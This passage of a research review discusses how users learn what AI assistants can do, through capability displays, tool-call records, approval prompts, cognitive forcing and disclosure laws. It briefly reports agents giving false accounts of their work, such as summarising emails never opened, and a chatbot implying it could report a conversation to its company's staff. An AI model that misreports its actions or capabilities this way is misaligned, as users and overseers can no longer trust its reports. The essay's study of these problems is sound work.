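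O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this idea, and the nearest experiments give it limited support. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant next to a post. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check, with a header giving the number of functions. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but the display had no other reliable effect, including on how intelligent or trustworthy the assistant seemed. The experiment didn't include a list of missing functions or test whether people would stop asking for them.

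Explaining abilities during a conversation has produced mixed results. In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) had people talk three times to an assistant that recommended recipes. After a misunderstanding, one version explained what it had understood and what it could do, while the other just asked people to repeat themselves. Both groups learned more about the assistant's abilities with practice, and the explanations made no significant difference. But the analysis included only 52 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

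In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), 120 people preferred a restaurant robot that explained its abilities without waiting for a misunderstanding, and they spoke to it more conversationally. That is a good reason to offer such explanations, but people can like an explanation without learning from it.

### Records of what the assistant did

A list of an assistant's abilities doesn't show whether it used them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent may never have opened the mailbox, the mailbox may have returned a different number of emails, or the emails may be about something else. Users often can't see which tools an agent called, so they can't tell whether the report is accurate.

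A record of an agent's tool calls could help. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a record that covers which tool the agent chose, what details it passed to the tool, what the tool returned and how that affected the agent's next steps. In the email example, the record would show whether the agent had opened the mailbox and how many emails it found, but someone would still have to read the emails to know what they were about. The record would also show whether a reminder was never set, or was set for 9 pm instead of 9 am. These records still have no standard format, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists creating one as an open priority.

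Such records help only if people look at them, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. The alternative is to ask for approval before each tool call, so that the user sees the action before it happens. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 451 employed adults who filled in a business travel request with a chatbot. Whether the chatbot asked first affected their combined ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness, as did age. But a chatbot can feel transparent to people who don't know what it did. People who see many requests for approval may also stop reading them, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests.

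### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this with an AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These *cognitive forcing* methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more.

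Later studies of language models had similar results. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which an AI that presented its explanations as questions made people better at spotting flawed claims. In Liao and Sundar's study, a compulsory checking button also lowered trust in false health information.

Whether a question makes people more careful seems to depend on its content and timing. Zheng and colleagues found that participants checked less when asked about their preferences before seeing the answer. They suggest, but have not tested, following the answer with a question that prompts people to compare it with their requirements, such as "Does this delivery date meet your deadline?"

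Any required step takes time even when the assistant is right, so it becomes harder to justify as errors get rarer. It makes the most sense before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as paying for a flight or deleting files.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

Many people learn what chatbots can do by using them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a study of 192 people in the German-speaking world who had learned to adjust their expectations. They often checked answers that mattered personally or professionally, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions. Degachi and colleagues argue that people can learn this way only if the system reveals enough about what it is doing. They cite earlier researchers who blamed a lack of transparency for users' failure to learn what voice assistants could do.

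There is less evidence that lessons help. Mao and colleagues cite a study in which training changed how much people talked about AI as if it were human, but not how human they rated it or how much they trusted it. Chen and colleagues' video on how language models produce text also had no clear effect on how much of a mind viewers saw in the models, though it may have made viewers more alert to contradictions.

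A brief description of a chatbot can change people's beliefs about it without necessarily making them more accurate. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, each participant talked to the same chatbot after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. A company's introduction to its chatbot could therefore mislead users as easily as inform them.

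Deciding what to teach is also hard because products change so quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest plain reports on how a model is likely to behave, since a test score of 85% means little to most people. Such reports could also include a warning that a model good at one task may not be good at another. But a lesson that chatbots can't set reminders would already be wrong for many products. Teaching people to look for the reminder in the product's list of scheduled tasks would be more useful, because that works whether or not the chatbot has a scheduler.

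### Laws that require disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Someone who opens ChatGPT probably needs no notice, but a customer who phones a bank and hears a natural-sounding voice might.

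Some American states have rules for *companion chatbots*, which can meet people's social needs. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires such a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

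These laws target the belief that there is a person at the other end, and a notice can make a large difference to people who would otherwise believe that. In a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with an offer. A voice chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as skilled staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Disclosure corrected the belief that the caller was a person, but it also led customers to underestimate the chatbot, which they thought less knowledgeable and less empathetic even though its ability was the same.

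Knowing that something is an AI doesn't tell people what it can do. All five of Tang and colleagues' setups would have needed the same notice that the user was talking to an AI, but only the one with a scheduler could deliver a reminder. Participants in *I'm Not Sure, But…* knew they were using an AI system, and those who saw it express no doubt still accepted two thirds of its wrong answers. Allan Brooks also knew that ChatGPT was an AI, but he needed to know that it couldn't report his conversation to OpenAI's staff.

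### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human are meant for people who forget this or stop believing it. In a 2026 article, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminders may do little for people who seek out a chatbot's company, because they already know what it is. Some confide in it for that reason, expecting it not to judge them or gossip. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study called the chatbot "just an AI" but still reasoned about it as a friend.

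Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could cause harm. A lonely person who feels that only a chatbot supports them may feel worse when told again that nobody is there. The risk is plausible, but their article makes an argument and doesn't report a trial, so it doesn't show how often this would happen or whether reminders would help other people more. They want researchers to study when and how to give reminders.

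Many people would also never see a repeated reminder, because their conversations last less than three hours. Brooks would have seen many, since he averaged about 14 hours a day over three weeks, or 300 hours in total. He would have learned nothing from them, though a suggestion to take a break might have been useful. A notice that appears when a chatbot claims to have feelings or to have contacted someone could address that belief as it arises, but the software would first have to detect that the claim is false.
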